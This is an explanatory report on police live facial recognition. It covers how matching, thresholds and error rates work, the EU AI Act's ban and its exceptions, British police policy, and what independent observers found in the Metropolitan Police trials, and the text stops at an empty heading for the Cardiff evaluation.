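# Do police exemptions for live facial recognition stay narrow? Evidence from trials, audits and courts

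## How live facial recognition works and how its errors are counted

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of stored face images, within seconds. Police use it in busy public places to find people they are looking for, with cameras mounted on vans or lampposts. When a passing face resembles a watchlist image closely enough, the system alerts a nearby officer, who decides whether to approach the person. The software has to process the face of everyone who walks past, even when police are looking for only a few people. Civil liberties groups object to LFR largely for this reason, and lawmakers and police forces have responded by limiting its use.

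Many of those limits are exemptions, which let police use a technology that the law otherwise bans or restricts, but only for certain purposes, people or places, or under certain procedures. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing them with a database, but allows it for a few purposes, such as searching for missing people. Supporters call such exemptions narrow, but once police have the cameras, new laws, new policies or everyday practice may extend them to more purposes, people, places, devices and agencies. Some kinds of limit may hold better than others, and some forms of oversight may change what police do while others have no effect. It is harder to tell whether exemptions stay narrow because most of the data come from Britain, where police forces largely wrote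 their own limits and never needed an exception to a ban. The *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, describes the current legal basis as a patchwork and proposes a law that would limit police discretion over when to use the technology and whom to put on a watchlist.

### One deployment, step by step

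Before a British police force uses live facial recognition, officers set out their reasons, the place and the hours, and a senior officer, usually a superintendent or above, authorises the deployment. Officers then build a watchlist for that operation, normally a small subset of the force's images and mostly custody photographs. The government's public guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes a list of people wanted by the police or the courts, and gives missing and vulnerable people as a further example. The College of Policing's *Watchlist*, part of the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, is broader. It also allows people whose presence at the location would breach a court order or bail conditions and, by exception, victims, possible witnesses and close associates of a wanted person. Under this guidance, forces should also choose a recent, good-quality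 image and load the list no more than 24 hours before the start, so that it does not include people the police have already found.

On the day, officers put up signs and point the cameras at a stretch of pavement called the zone of recognition. It is smaller than the camera's full view because faces at the edges are too small or blurred to use. The software first detects which patches of the picture are faces. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test for two British forces by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, lists the settings that govern this step, including the minimum distance in pixels between the eyes and how squarely the face must point at the camera. Strict settings leave some faces undetected. When Mansfield loosened them, the system recognised more of the people it was meant to find, but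 some of the extra faces were of poor quality and more prone to false matches. To keep up with a crowd, the system may also process only some of the faces in each frame, or only some of the frames.

A neural network then turns each detected face into a template, a list of numbers that encodes its features. The network has no built-in knowledge of any particular person, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its developers train it on labelled photographs of other people until it produces similar numbers for two pictures of the same face and dissimilar numbers for different faces. The system compares the passer-by's template with those made in the same way from the watchlist images, and computes a similarity score for each pair. In the most common design, a watchlist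 of 2,000 images means 2,000 comparisons for each passing face.

The threshold is the similarity score above which the system raises an alert, and police can change it. Vendors use different scales, so thresholds cannot be compared across products. The default in NEC's NeoFace, which Mansfield tested, is 0.6, while some forces have run Corsight's Apollo 4 at 55. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) adds that no fixed threshold suits every image quality, because the best value depends on conditions that the operator cannot know beforehand. The paper leaves the operator to decide how to balance missed matches against false alerts.

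When a score passes the threshold, officers nearby receive the camera still side by side with the best-matching watchlist image. In Mansfield's set-up, the system also ignored a second alert for the same person within 30 seconds, so that someone walking slowly was not counted twice. An officer compares the two pictures, taking into account the light, the angle and the age of the photograph, and may reject the match. Otherwise the officer approaches and talks to the person, which may lead to an arrest, a check of licence or bail conditions, or an apology. The officer has to compare the pictures and reach the person before they disappear into the crowd.

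The system automatically deletes everyone else's biometric data, immediately according to the government's guide and after a few seconds according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023). The force deletes the watchlist when the operation ends. Deletion restricts what police can later do with passers-by's data but does not reduce the number of people whose faces they scan.

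### Retrospective and operator-initiated searches

Police use much the same software in two other ways. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator searches a database for faces similar to that of an unknown person in a recorded image, such as one from a security camera or doorbell. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person, usually by phone, and immediately tries to identify them, typically because they cannot or will not give a name. South Wales Police and Gwent Police were using an app for this when the government published its guide in December 2025, and the Metropolitan Police in London has since announced a six-month trial.

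Mansfield found that neither use involved a threshold in British policing. The system returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, however dissimilar they are. Grother and colleagues point out that such a search always produces candidates, even when the person is not in the database, so its false positive rate is always 100% and it relies on the human reviewer to reject wrong matches. Live use differs because nobody has selected the people whose faces are searched. The system scans thousands of strangers in a day, and a threshold has to dismiss nearly all of them without human help.

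### Two error rates and two denominators

Testers describe the accuracy of a live system with two rates. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. British police documents often call these the true recognition rate and the false alert rate. In an example from the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the system flags nine of ten watchlisted people who pass, a TPIR of 90%, and wrongly flags one of a thousand people who pass, an FPIR of 0.1%.

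Police can estimate FPIR from the records of an ordinary deployment, because they know roughly how many people passed and how many alerts were wrong. TPIR is harder to measure because nobody knows how many wanted people walked by without an alert. Police can measure it only by putting known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist, sending them through the crowd and counting how often the system finds them, as the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) makes clear.

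Suppose 20,000 people pass the camera, 5 of them on the watchlist, and the system has a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 1 in 10,000. On average it correctly flags 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 people and wrongly flags about 19,995 ÷ 10,000, or 2. An official could truthfully report that the system made a mistake about one face in 10,000, and a critic that about 31% of alerts (2 in every 6.5) were false. The figures differ because people not on the watchlist so outnumber those on it that even a tiny error rate produces a number of false alerts comparable to the number of correct ones.

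Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, argues that police quote the rate per face because it makes the technology look better. In its hypothetical case, a system scans 100,000 people, raises 17 alerts and gets every one wrong, yet has an error rate of only 0.017%. The arithmetic is right, and the rate per face alone doesn't show how likely an alert is to be correct. But the share of alerts that are false is a poor measure of the software, because it depends on how many wanted people pass the camera. Suppose a system wrongly flags two passers-by. If 50 wanted people also pass and it flags 45 of them, about 4% of its alerts are false. If no wanted people pass, all of its alerts are false, even though the system and its setting are the same. A passer-by needs the rate per face to know the chance of a wrongful alert, and an officer needs the share of false alerts to know how far to trust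 one. Anyone judging whether a deployment was worth its intrusion needs the raw counts behind both.

The College of Policing separates false alerts that an officer rejects by comparing the pictures from those that prove wrong only after the officer has approached the person. Only the second kind involves a stop. An alert counts as true once someone judges that the two pictures show the same person, and as a confirmed true alert only after an encounter. Big Brother Watch reports that its observers saw people trigger alerts without being stopped, and that police sometimes recorded these matches as true. A total of "true alerts" may therefore include identifications that no officer confirmed in person.

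### Why a longer watchlist brings more false alerts

The size of the watchlist affects accuracy directly. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold, and let *N* be the number of images on the watchlist. A stranger passes without an alert only if all *N* comparisons stay below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so, as set out in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*,

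FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *N* × *f* is small, this is very nearly *N* × *f*. Take an *f* of 1 in 20 million. A watchlist of 2,000 images gives an FPIR of 1 in 10,000, the figure in the invented deployment. A watchlist of 18,000 gives about 9 in 10,000, and the expected number of false alerts rises from 2 to 18. (The shortcut fails for very large databases: with 20 million images *N* × *f* equals 1, while the full formula gives 63%.)

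The effect on the share of false alerts depends on who is added to the watchlist. The table continues the invented example, with 20,000 passers-by in every row.

| Watchlist and setting | Listed people who pass | True alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 images | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| 18,000 images; none of the added people pass | 5 | 4.5 | 18 | 80% |
| 18,000 images; the added people are as likely to pass as the rest | 45 | 40.5 | 18 | 31% |
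| 18,000 images; higher threshold restores the old FPIR, TPIR falls to 80%; none of the added people pass | 5 | 4 | 2 | 33% |

If a force adds people who are as likely to be in that street as those already listed, true and false alerts grow together. If it adds everyone it would like to find, wherever they live, its results move towards the second row. Either way, nine times as many strangers draw an alert. The College of Policing's rule of thumb would allow this, because it suggests a false positive identification rate (FPIR) below 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios, and the rate here is 9 in 10,000.

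Raising the threshold brings false alerts back down, but the system then misses more people on the watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), each rise of 3.5 points on that product's scale roughly halved the false positive identification rate (FPIR). This implies that a watchlist nine times as long would need a threshold about 11 points higher to keep FPIR the same.

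The formula may not apply to every system. NIST notes that most search algorithms make all *N* comparisons independently, but a significant minority do not. Grother and colleagues found several whose FPIR hardly changed with database size, apparently including one from NEC, the maker of NeoFace. The College of Policing advises that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass and less on watchlist size, whereas under the formula doubling either has the same effect. Mansfield nevertheless ran NeoFace against about 178,000 images and scaled the result down proportionally to estimate performance on shorter lists. If the police version behaves like the NEC prototype that NIST tested, shortening the watchlist would reduce false alerts by less than that scaling suggests. Only a test with watchlists of several lengths would show whether it does.

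The false alert rate depends on who is on the watchlist as well as how many people are on it. The software is usually more likely to falsely match two people of the same sex and of similar age and origin than two people who differ in those respects. NIST therefore extends the formula by adding up the false match rates for each group, weighted by the number of people from that group on the list. Adding a thousand young men of one ethnicity to a watchlist tends to raise the false alert rate mostly for young men of that ethnicity in the crowd, including those with no connection to the police.

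A longer watchlist may also make the officer's check harder. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, built six-photo line-ups in which the suspect was an innocent look-alike, the top match that face recognition software had found in a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. Participants acting as witnesses picked the innocent person more often when the collection was larger, and were more confident in the mistake. The result may not fully carry over to live alerts, because the experiment used only photographs of African-American men and its participants worked from memory, whereas an officer has both pictures and soon the person too. Still, if a force lengthens its watchlist and raises the threshold to compensate, the false alerts that remain are the ones in which the stranger looks most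 like the wanted person.

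## What the exemptions allow on paper

The exact wording of the EU's exceptions and of British police policy matters because a use that looks like an expansion may have been permitted from the start.

### The EU ban and its three exceptions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three objectives. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the full wording in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban covers use only, so companies may still sell these systems. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a banned use in which police put mobile facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people, which is very similar to what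 British forces do on high streets.

One exception lets police search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for any missing person. The text does not require the missing person to be in danger.

Another exemption lets police use the technology to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The test for terrorism is looser, because the threat only has to be genuine and foreseeable. A recital adds that serious disruption of critical infrastructure may also create an imminent threat to life, for instance by cutting off basic supplies.

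The remaining exception covers suspects, and it is probably the one with most room for everyday policing. Police may locate or identify a person suspected of a serious crime in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, and it must also be on a closed list. The European Commission's *Annex II* sets out the 16 entries on that list:

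- terrorism, sabotage, and the hijacking of aircraft or ships
- murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, and kidnapping or hostage-taking
- trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, human organs or nuclear material
- sexual exploitation of children
- organised or armed robbery
- environmental crime
- crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court
- participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these

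The list leaves out theft, burglary, fraud and common assault. The drafters started from the 32 categories of offence in the law on the European arrest warrant and kept those for which they thought live identification could plausibly be necessary. The four-year test is weaker than it sounds because it is based on the maximum sentence the law allows, not the sentence a particular suspect is likely to get. A small-time dealer may qualify in a country that sets a high maximum for all drug trafficking. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, predicts that practice will also differ between countries because each defines the offences in its own criminal law.

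### What police must do before and after each use

None of the exceptions takes effect by itself. A country must first pass a law that allows live identification, says which objectives and offences it covers, and sets the rules for requesting, granting and supervising authorisations. It may adopt all the exceptions, some of them or none, and it may be stricter than the Act. Without such a law, the ban is total. (Denmark is not bound by these rules, and Ireland is not bound where it has stayed out of the EU's police and judicial cooperation.)

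A police force in a country with such a law must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who the system will affect, how it might harm them and how the force will reduce the risk. The force must also register the system in an EU database. In an emergency it may start using the system before registering it, but the text contains no similar exception for the impact assessment.

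Each use also needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police must give reasons for their request. The authority may approve it only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the period, area and people strictly necessary. In urgent cases, the police may begin without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. A recital limits this to situations where asking first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

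During the operation, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The Future of Privacy Forum, summarising the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, describes this as a single-target rule that does not apply to terrorist threats. Under a recital, the reference database should also suit each case. A watchlist of several thousand people wanted for a mixture of offences is hard to reconcile with either requirement. Police may not arrest someone, or make any other decision that harms them legally, solely because the system flagged them. Under the guidelines, two competent people must separately confirm the match. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

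Afterwards, the force notifies the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in that country. These authorities report every year to the Commission, which must publish annual figures for the EU. The Commission's template for the national reports must include the number of authorisations police requested and the decisions on those requests. A high approval rate combined with rising requests would be an early sign of routine use. But the reports leave out sensitive operational data, so they may not show where police used the cameras or whom they were looking for.

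The Act sets no limit on hours, cameras, area or watchlist size. It leaves those limits to national law and to whoever authorises each use, so a lenient authority could approve long and wide deployments without any change to the Act. This is partly why campaigners and analysts disagree about the article. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues that the exceptions may legitimise a practice that no EU country had explicitly allowed before. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the overlapping requirements leave very little room for lawful use. Both could be right, because EDRi is predicting what governments will do with the exceptions, while the Future of Privacy Forum is describing how hard they are to use as written.

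### Uses that fall outside the ban

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) applies only when the identification is remote, happens in real time, takes place somewhere open to the public, and is for law enforcement. Uses outside the ban may still be "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that are lawful but subject to special duties, or they may have no special duties attached.

| Condition | Example of a use that does not meet it | Treatment under the AI Act |
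|---|---|---|
| Remote | An officer checks the face of someone who is present and refuses to give a name | No prior authorisation under the Act; other EU and national law applies |
| Real time | Police search recorded stadium footage after a fight | High-risk, with extra rules for retrospective use |
| Publicly accessible | Police scan faces in a closed facility | High-risk |
| Law enforcement purpose | A shop scans customers for known thieves on its own behalf | High-risk, and subject to general data protection law |

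The Future of Privacy Forum notes that police cannot escape the ban by adding a short artificial delay or putting up a sign that declares a square private. A privately owned shopping centre counts as publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter. However, EDRi points out that the definition of publicly accessible spaces excludes borders and migration detention centres.

Other boundaries may be easier to get around. In examples published to help classify systems, the European Commission does not count a stadium-gate camera that compares each person stepping up to it with a list of banned fans as remote, because visitors actively take part. It also does not class software that police use to track a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline as high-risk, because the software uses no biometric data. Police who cannot lawfully scan a crowd for a face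 might therefore still be able to track someone across a city by their clothing.

EDRi reads the Act as already prohibiting remote identification by anyone other than police, including private companies, while the Future of Privacy Forum classes companies' use of it as high-risk. The recitals support the Future of Privacy Forum's reading of the Act, but they add that general data protection law forbids most such processing and that national regulators have already stopped some of it. A shop that uses remote identification is therefore outside the Act's ban but may well be breaking data protection law.

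The rules for searching recorded images are much looser. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of organisations using high-risk systems, requires police searching for a person suspected or convicted of an offence to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority may grant it if its decision is binding and open to court review, but, unlike for live use, the text does not say that this authority must be independent. There is no list of offences and no minimum sentence. Police also need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. That exemption probably covers the most common kind of retrospective search, which tries to identify an unknown face.

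The retrospective rules forbid untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a specific missing person. Police must also record each use in the case file and submit annual reports. But Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a post on an academic law blog, rightly stresses that much depends on whether a search counts as live or retrospective, since the same cameras and software can do both.

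### Which rules apply now

The ban and its exceptions are in force, but most of the high-risk rules are not. EDRi expected the rules on retrospective use to apply from about the middle of 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for remote biometric identification and the other systems in the same annex to 2 December 2027. The official reasons were that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late.

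The delay may last longer for equipment that police already have. Systems in service before December 2027 are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs a retrospective search tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for nearly three years without following the Act's authorisation rule, though data protection law would still apply.

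The Omnibus did not change the exceptions for live use. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which lists the amendments one by one, shows two additions to Article 5, both about AI-generated sexual images, and no change to point (h). A small procedural change does let police fill in parts of the fundamental rights assessment by referring to the data protection assessment they have already done. The article describing the fundamental rights assessment has been postponed, but Article 5 separately requires a completed assessment for live use, so police most likely still need one.

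### The British arrangement

No British statute deals specifically with live facial recognition. Police rely on their common-law power to prevent and detect crime, which does not list permitted technologies. General laws restrict how they use the technology. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires any interference with private life to be lawful and proportionate. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive and, unless the person consents, lets police process it only where this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. The Equality Act 2010 requires forces to consider how their practices affect people of different races, sexes and ages. These laws apply to every deployment, but they do not specify which crimes justify one, where it may take place or who may be on the watchlist.

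Police policy fills that gap, and each force adopts its own within the College of Policing's guidance. The most important example is the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024, which the High Court has since reviewed. It allows deployments in three situations, which it calls use cases:

- at hotspots, meaning places where crime is concentrated or where missing people are likely to be
- in protective security operations, for example around a major public event
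- where specific intelligence suggests that someone eligible for the watchlist will be at a particular place

The watchlist may include people wanted by the police or the courts, people whose presence would breach bail conditions or a court order, missing people at risk of harm, and people who pose a risk of harm to themselves or others. Most of these categories depend on a person's status, such as being wanted, rather than on a closed list of offences like the EU's.

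The AI Act has no equivalent to the hotspot use case, in which a force chooses a place and then fills the watchlist with people it would like to find there. The Act requires police to start with a person or a threat and then justify the place. Someone wanted for shoplifting could be on a watchlist in London, but a French or German force could not lawfully scan a street for them. A senior officer of the force authorises a hotspot deployment, whereas the EU requires authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

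### What British evidence can show about the EU

The British record is good evidence about the software, the accuracy of its alerts, how officers respond to them, and which new uses police ask for once they have the equipment. These depend mainly on the technology and the demands of police work, which are much the same in Lyon as in London.

British experience is weaker evidence about whether legal exceptions hold. When a British force wants to use LFR for a new purpose, it can usually rewrite its own policy, provided the result is still lawful. A force in the EU would need a new national law, and if the purpose were outside the three objectives, it would need an amendment to the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. If British limits widen quickly, that may only show that limits are easy to change when the police write them, so British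 experience may overstate the risk in the EU.

A national law that expressly authorises live identification could also make police readier to use it, because it would remove some of the legal uncertainty that British forces have worked under. That uncertainty, with campaigners ready to sue, may have made them cautious. British policy limits also have some legal weight, since a court may find that a force acted unlawfully by departing from its published policy without good reason. The two systems are therefore closer than "law versus guidance" suggests, but they still differ greatly in who can change the limits and how publicly they must do it.

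British limits that held would be more informative. If a limit survived even though the force could easily have rewritten it, a similar limit in a statute would probably survive too, as long as European police faced similar pressure to expand their use of the technology.

### A yardstick for widening

Arguments about "mission creep" often lump together very different changes. One useful way to separate them is to check whether an exemption has widened in any of five respects from what the written rules first allowed.

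| | EU exceptions for live use | Metropolitan Police policy, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Victims and missing people; serious threats; suspects in listed crimes | Hotspots; protective security; specific intelligence |
| People | Specifically targeted individuals | Watchlist categories, mostly based on status |
| Places | Any public space, within limits set for each use | Places that fit one of the use cases |
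| Devices | Any device | The use cases do not depend on the type of camera |
| Agencies | Law enforcement authorities, or bodies acting for them | One force |

"People" here means those police may look for, not the passers-by they scan. The number scanned can grow enormously without the exemption widening, and a force that doubles its deployments under the same rules doubles the intrusion. The comparison therefore needs to show deployment counts next to the five questions. It should also record limits that became tighter, since counting only expansions would make every exemption seem to keep widening.

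How each change came about also matters. A legislature may extend the exemption, a police force or ministry may rewrite a policy, or officers may break the rules. A country that adopts a second of the AI Act's exceptions has widened its national law even though the EU's limit has not changed.

Some people would object to counting new laws as failures of the original limit. If a parliament debates an extension in public and votes for it, they could say, the limit has worked, because the police could not expand their use without asking. A country that found live identification useful and accurate for finding kidnapped children might also reasonably allow it for finding murderers. If every such decision counted as a failure, no exemption could pass the test, however well police obeyed its limits.

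This is right about whether police keep to the rules, and a legislated extension should not count as a breach. But people asked to accept a narrow exemption also want to know what it will lead to. Once a force has bought the cameras, trained its officers and collected success stories, the next extension costs less and is easier to argue for, and a vote in parliament does not change that. Opponents who warn that an exemption will grow are predicting its eventual scope, so an openly legislated extension is evidence for their prediction even if every officer obeyed the law. Under the yardstick, it therefore counts as widening by law, separate from widening by practice, which is the only kind that shows police ignoring a limit.

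A lack of reported breaches is weak evidence that a limit held if nobody outside the police has checked. The limit is also untested if police have had no reason to exceed it.

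## What independent observers saw in the first trials

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten deployments of live facial recognition between August 2016 and February 2019 and called them trials. South Wales Police ran 69 between 2017 and 2020 and also called them trials. Both forces wrote their own rules during the trials and let university researchers study how officers applied them.

### The Essex study of the Met

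For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial* (2019), Fussey and Murray followed the last six of the Met's deployments from beginning to end. Fussey, a criminologist at the University of Essex, joined officers in the control rooms where the alerts arrived, talked to the teams who stopped people on the street, and attended the briefing and debriefing for each deployment. Murray, a human rights lawyer also at Essex, analysed the Met's documents justifying the trials. A public research council paid for the work, and the Met gave the researchers access to key planning meetings and to every member of staff they asked to speak to. They began only after the fourth deployment, so they could not examine in detail how the force had decided to hold trials.

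| Deployment | Date | Watchlist size | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival | August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival | August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Port of Hull, with Humberside Police | June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford (observed) | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford (observed) | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho (observed) | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
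| Soho (observed) | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
| Romford (observed) | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford (observed) | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

Some planners justified lengthening the watchlist several times by arguing that a longer list would bring more matches. The counts can't show whether they were right, because the crowds, hours, cameras and software also changed. The same list produced five alerts one day in Soho and nine the next.

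### Forty-two alerts and four error rates

The six observed deployments produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray set aside three that came before the street teams were in place and one that repeated an earlier alert for the same person, which left 42. Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four of them in the crowd, and checked the identity of 22. Eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

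*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019), a report in the trade magazine Police Professional, used this result to call the system 81% inaccurate. Fussey and Murray were more careful, writing that eight matches were *verifiably* correct, because nobody established who 20 of the people flagged were. If officers were right about all 16 alerts they rejected, then between 8 and 12 of the 42 alerts were correct (19% to 29%). Officers may also have rejected some true matches. In Soho, an officer arrested a man whose identity check confirmed the alert, then looked at the pictures in the van and immediately thought the match was false.

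The Met had seen a draft and declined to reply to it. Thompson reported that after publication, Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball called the tone "negative and unbalanced" and said the deployments had successfully identified wanted offenders. The force preferred to calculate its error rate as a share of all faces scanned, which gave 0.1%. In the South Wales trials, evaluators used a different definition, counting an alert as false if the officer who compared the pictures rejected it.

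| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that no identity check confirmed | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| Stops of the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that officers rejected (South Wales definition) | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Errors per face scanned (the Met's measure) | Divided by all faces | 0.1% |

The Met's figure may be too low. *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (Yeung and Li, 2025), which compares police trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice, puts the total for all ten London deployments at about 18,260 faces. The 34 unconfirmed alerts from the last six deployments alone would be nearly 0.2% of that. This rate per face is still tiny, and it is compatible with the 81% because the two figures have different denominators, as explained earlier.

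The 64% figure matters most to the public because it is the share of stops that officers made in error. It is also the least certain. Even if the 22 stops were a random sample, which they were not, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 43% to 80%.

### Watchlists that were out of date

Officers assembled each watchlist largely by hand, retyping details from one database into another and taking screenshots of photographs that would not transfer. The databases updated at different speeds, so every list was somewhat out of date by the day of the deployment. In its data protection impact assessment of July 2018, the Met promised to review the list no more than two days before each operation. That promise still applied in December, when the force used a Soho watchlist that officers had built nearly two weeks earlier. Fussey and Murray doubted that the Met could have kept the promise.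 The force removed it before the Romford deployments.

The delay affected real stops. In Soho, the system flagged a man whom the Met's warrant database listed as wanted for serious violence. The courts had already dealt with that offence, but a more current database showed that he was wanted for malicious communications, and officers arrested him for that. In Romford, the system flagged a 15-year-old boy whose case was also closed, and flagged him again when he walked back past the cameras that afternoon. Both are among the eight verified correct matches, so in at least a quarter of those matches the reason for listing the person no longer applied.

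It was also unclear who belonged on the watchlist. "Wanted" could mean that a court had issued a warrant, or only that police wanted to question someone. At two deployments, officers told the researchers that names had come straight from the Met's crime reports, which include unfiltered statements by victims and witnesses, though others in the force disputed this. At Stratford, officers gave violence as the main reason for listing people but added other offences of "local interest". At least once, officers asked to add names minutes before the start. Big Brother Watch reported that the list for Remembrance Sunday in 2017, before the Essex study began, consisted of "fixated individuals" whom police did not want for any crime, and the Met did not deny it.

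Some of these limits became tighter from Soho onwards, when the stated criterion was being wanted for violent offences and officers stopped mentioning missing people. But a narrow watchlist can still lead to police action against people it was not meant to cover. The man in Soho would probably not have qualified for the watchlist on his remaining offence, and officers arrested at least one person for something else after stopping them on a false match.

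The place and time of a deployment did not always fit its justification either. Police justified the second Stratford deployment with figures on violence across the borough, but put the cameras at a shopping centre some distance from where the offences clustered. In Soho, the briefings described violence that peaked at weekends between 11 pm and 4 am, but the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday from about 8 am to 4 pm. The Met had practical reasons, including a shortage of night officers before Christmas and a need to test the cameras in daylight. These reasons explain the timing of an experiment, but not why scanning weekday shoppers was necessary to prevent violence on weekend nights.

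### How officers treated an alert

Officers heard at every briefing that an alert was not enough to establish someone's identity. They rejected 38% of the alerts, and slightly more in the later deployments. Fussey and Murray still described a "presumption to intervene", which came largely from how the Met had organised the work.

One cause was that street teams stood close to the cameras so as not to lose people, which left the control room only moments to compare the pictures. Some control room officers therefore radioed out a description while still deciding whether the pictures matched, and each time the street team tried to stop the person.

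The other cause was that, at the last Romford deployment, officers on the street could also see the alerts on handheld devices. On at least five occasions, they made the decision to stop someone. They frequently overruled the control room when it did not want a stop, but never when it did. Either group could start a stop, and neither used the second check to prevent one. The EU guidelines' requirement that two people separately confirm a match will only help if both have to agree.

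False alerts could lead to frightening stops. Yeung and Li describe one, first raised by the civil liberties group Liberty, in which five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old black schoolboy who was walking with his mother. The officers led him by the wrists into a side street before they found that the alert was wrong.

A researcher in the control room can see when officers depart from written instructions, but observation is a poor way to measure how often this happens. The police chose the dates of the six deployments, so they can't be treated as a sample of deployments in general, and officers may have taken more care because an academic was watching. Observation also can't easily identify causes. Officers may have rejected more alerts in later deployments because they had grown more sceptical, or because the alerts had changed. Urquhart and Miranda (2022) interviewed 26 frontline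 British officers and found scepticism about the technology's accuracy and usefulness. The officers who ran the trials may have been keener than their colleagues, or doubts may count for less when an alert arrives and the person is walking away.

### Consent and the legal basis

The Met treated LFR as open surveillance that depends on public consent, so Fussey and Murray asked whether passers-by knew about the cameras and could avoid them without being penalised.

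Uniformed officers handed out leaflets and explained the technology, often at length. But the Stratford and Romford leaflets gave less information about whom the police were looking for than those at the 2017 Carnival. On the first morning in Soho, the van was unmarked and people walked through the cameras' view before they reached the signs. At the other deployments, the signs stood outside the cameras' range. Avoiding the cameras meant crossing the road in some places and walking an extra 18 minutes in another.

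According to Yeung and Li, the Stratford briefings told officers that turning away from the cameras was not in itself grounds for suspicion, but officers treated it as suspicious during the trials. They arrested some people who had avoided the cameras, for offences less serious than those used to justify the operation. In Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face. Because the Met combined a research trial with a police operation, officers had to decide whether someone avoiding the cameras was exercising the right not to take part in research or had something to hide.

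The London Policing Ethics Panel, an advisory body, surveyed 1,092 Londoners and found that 57% considered police use of live facial recognition acceptable, although support was below half among people under 40. This general support does not show that any particular passer-by agreed to be scanned.

Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. Under human rights law, an interference with private life must be necessary in a democratic society and have a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities will use it. The Met cited six sources of law, but the researchers thought only two, the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, could even implicitly authorise LFR, and that both were too vague. The earliest legal justification they obtained was dated July 2018, after five deployments, though they could not rule out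 an earlier version. In it, the Met classed the technology as "non-intrusive" and barely considered the effect on people who were not on the watchlist.

The Met accepted part of this criticism. In a statement that the Greater London Authority published with the ethics panel's report, it said there was "currently no specific legal framework" for the technology but that it would continue the trials. Fussey and Murray called for all live trials to stop until police had dealt with their concerns. The argument about the legal basis went to court in a case against South Wales Police, not the Met.

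### The Cardiff evaluation of South Wales Police

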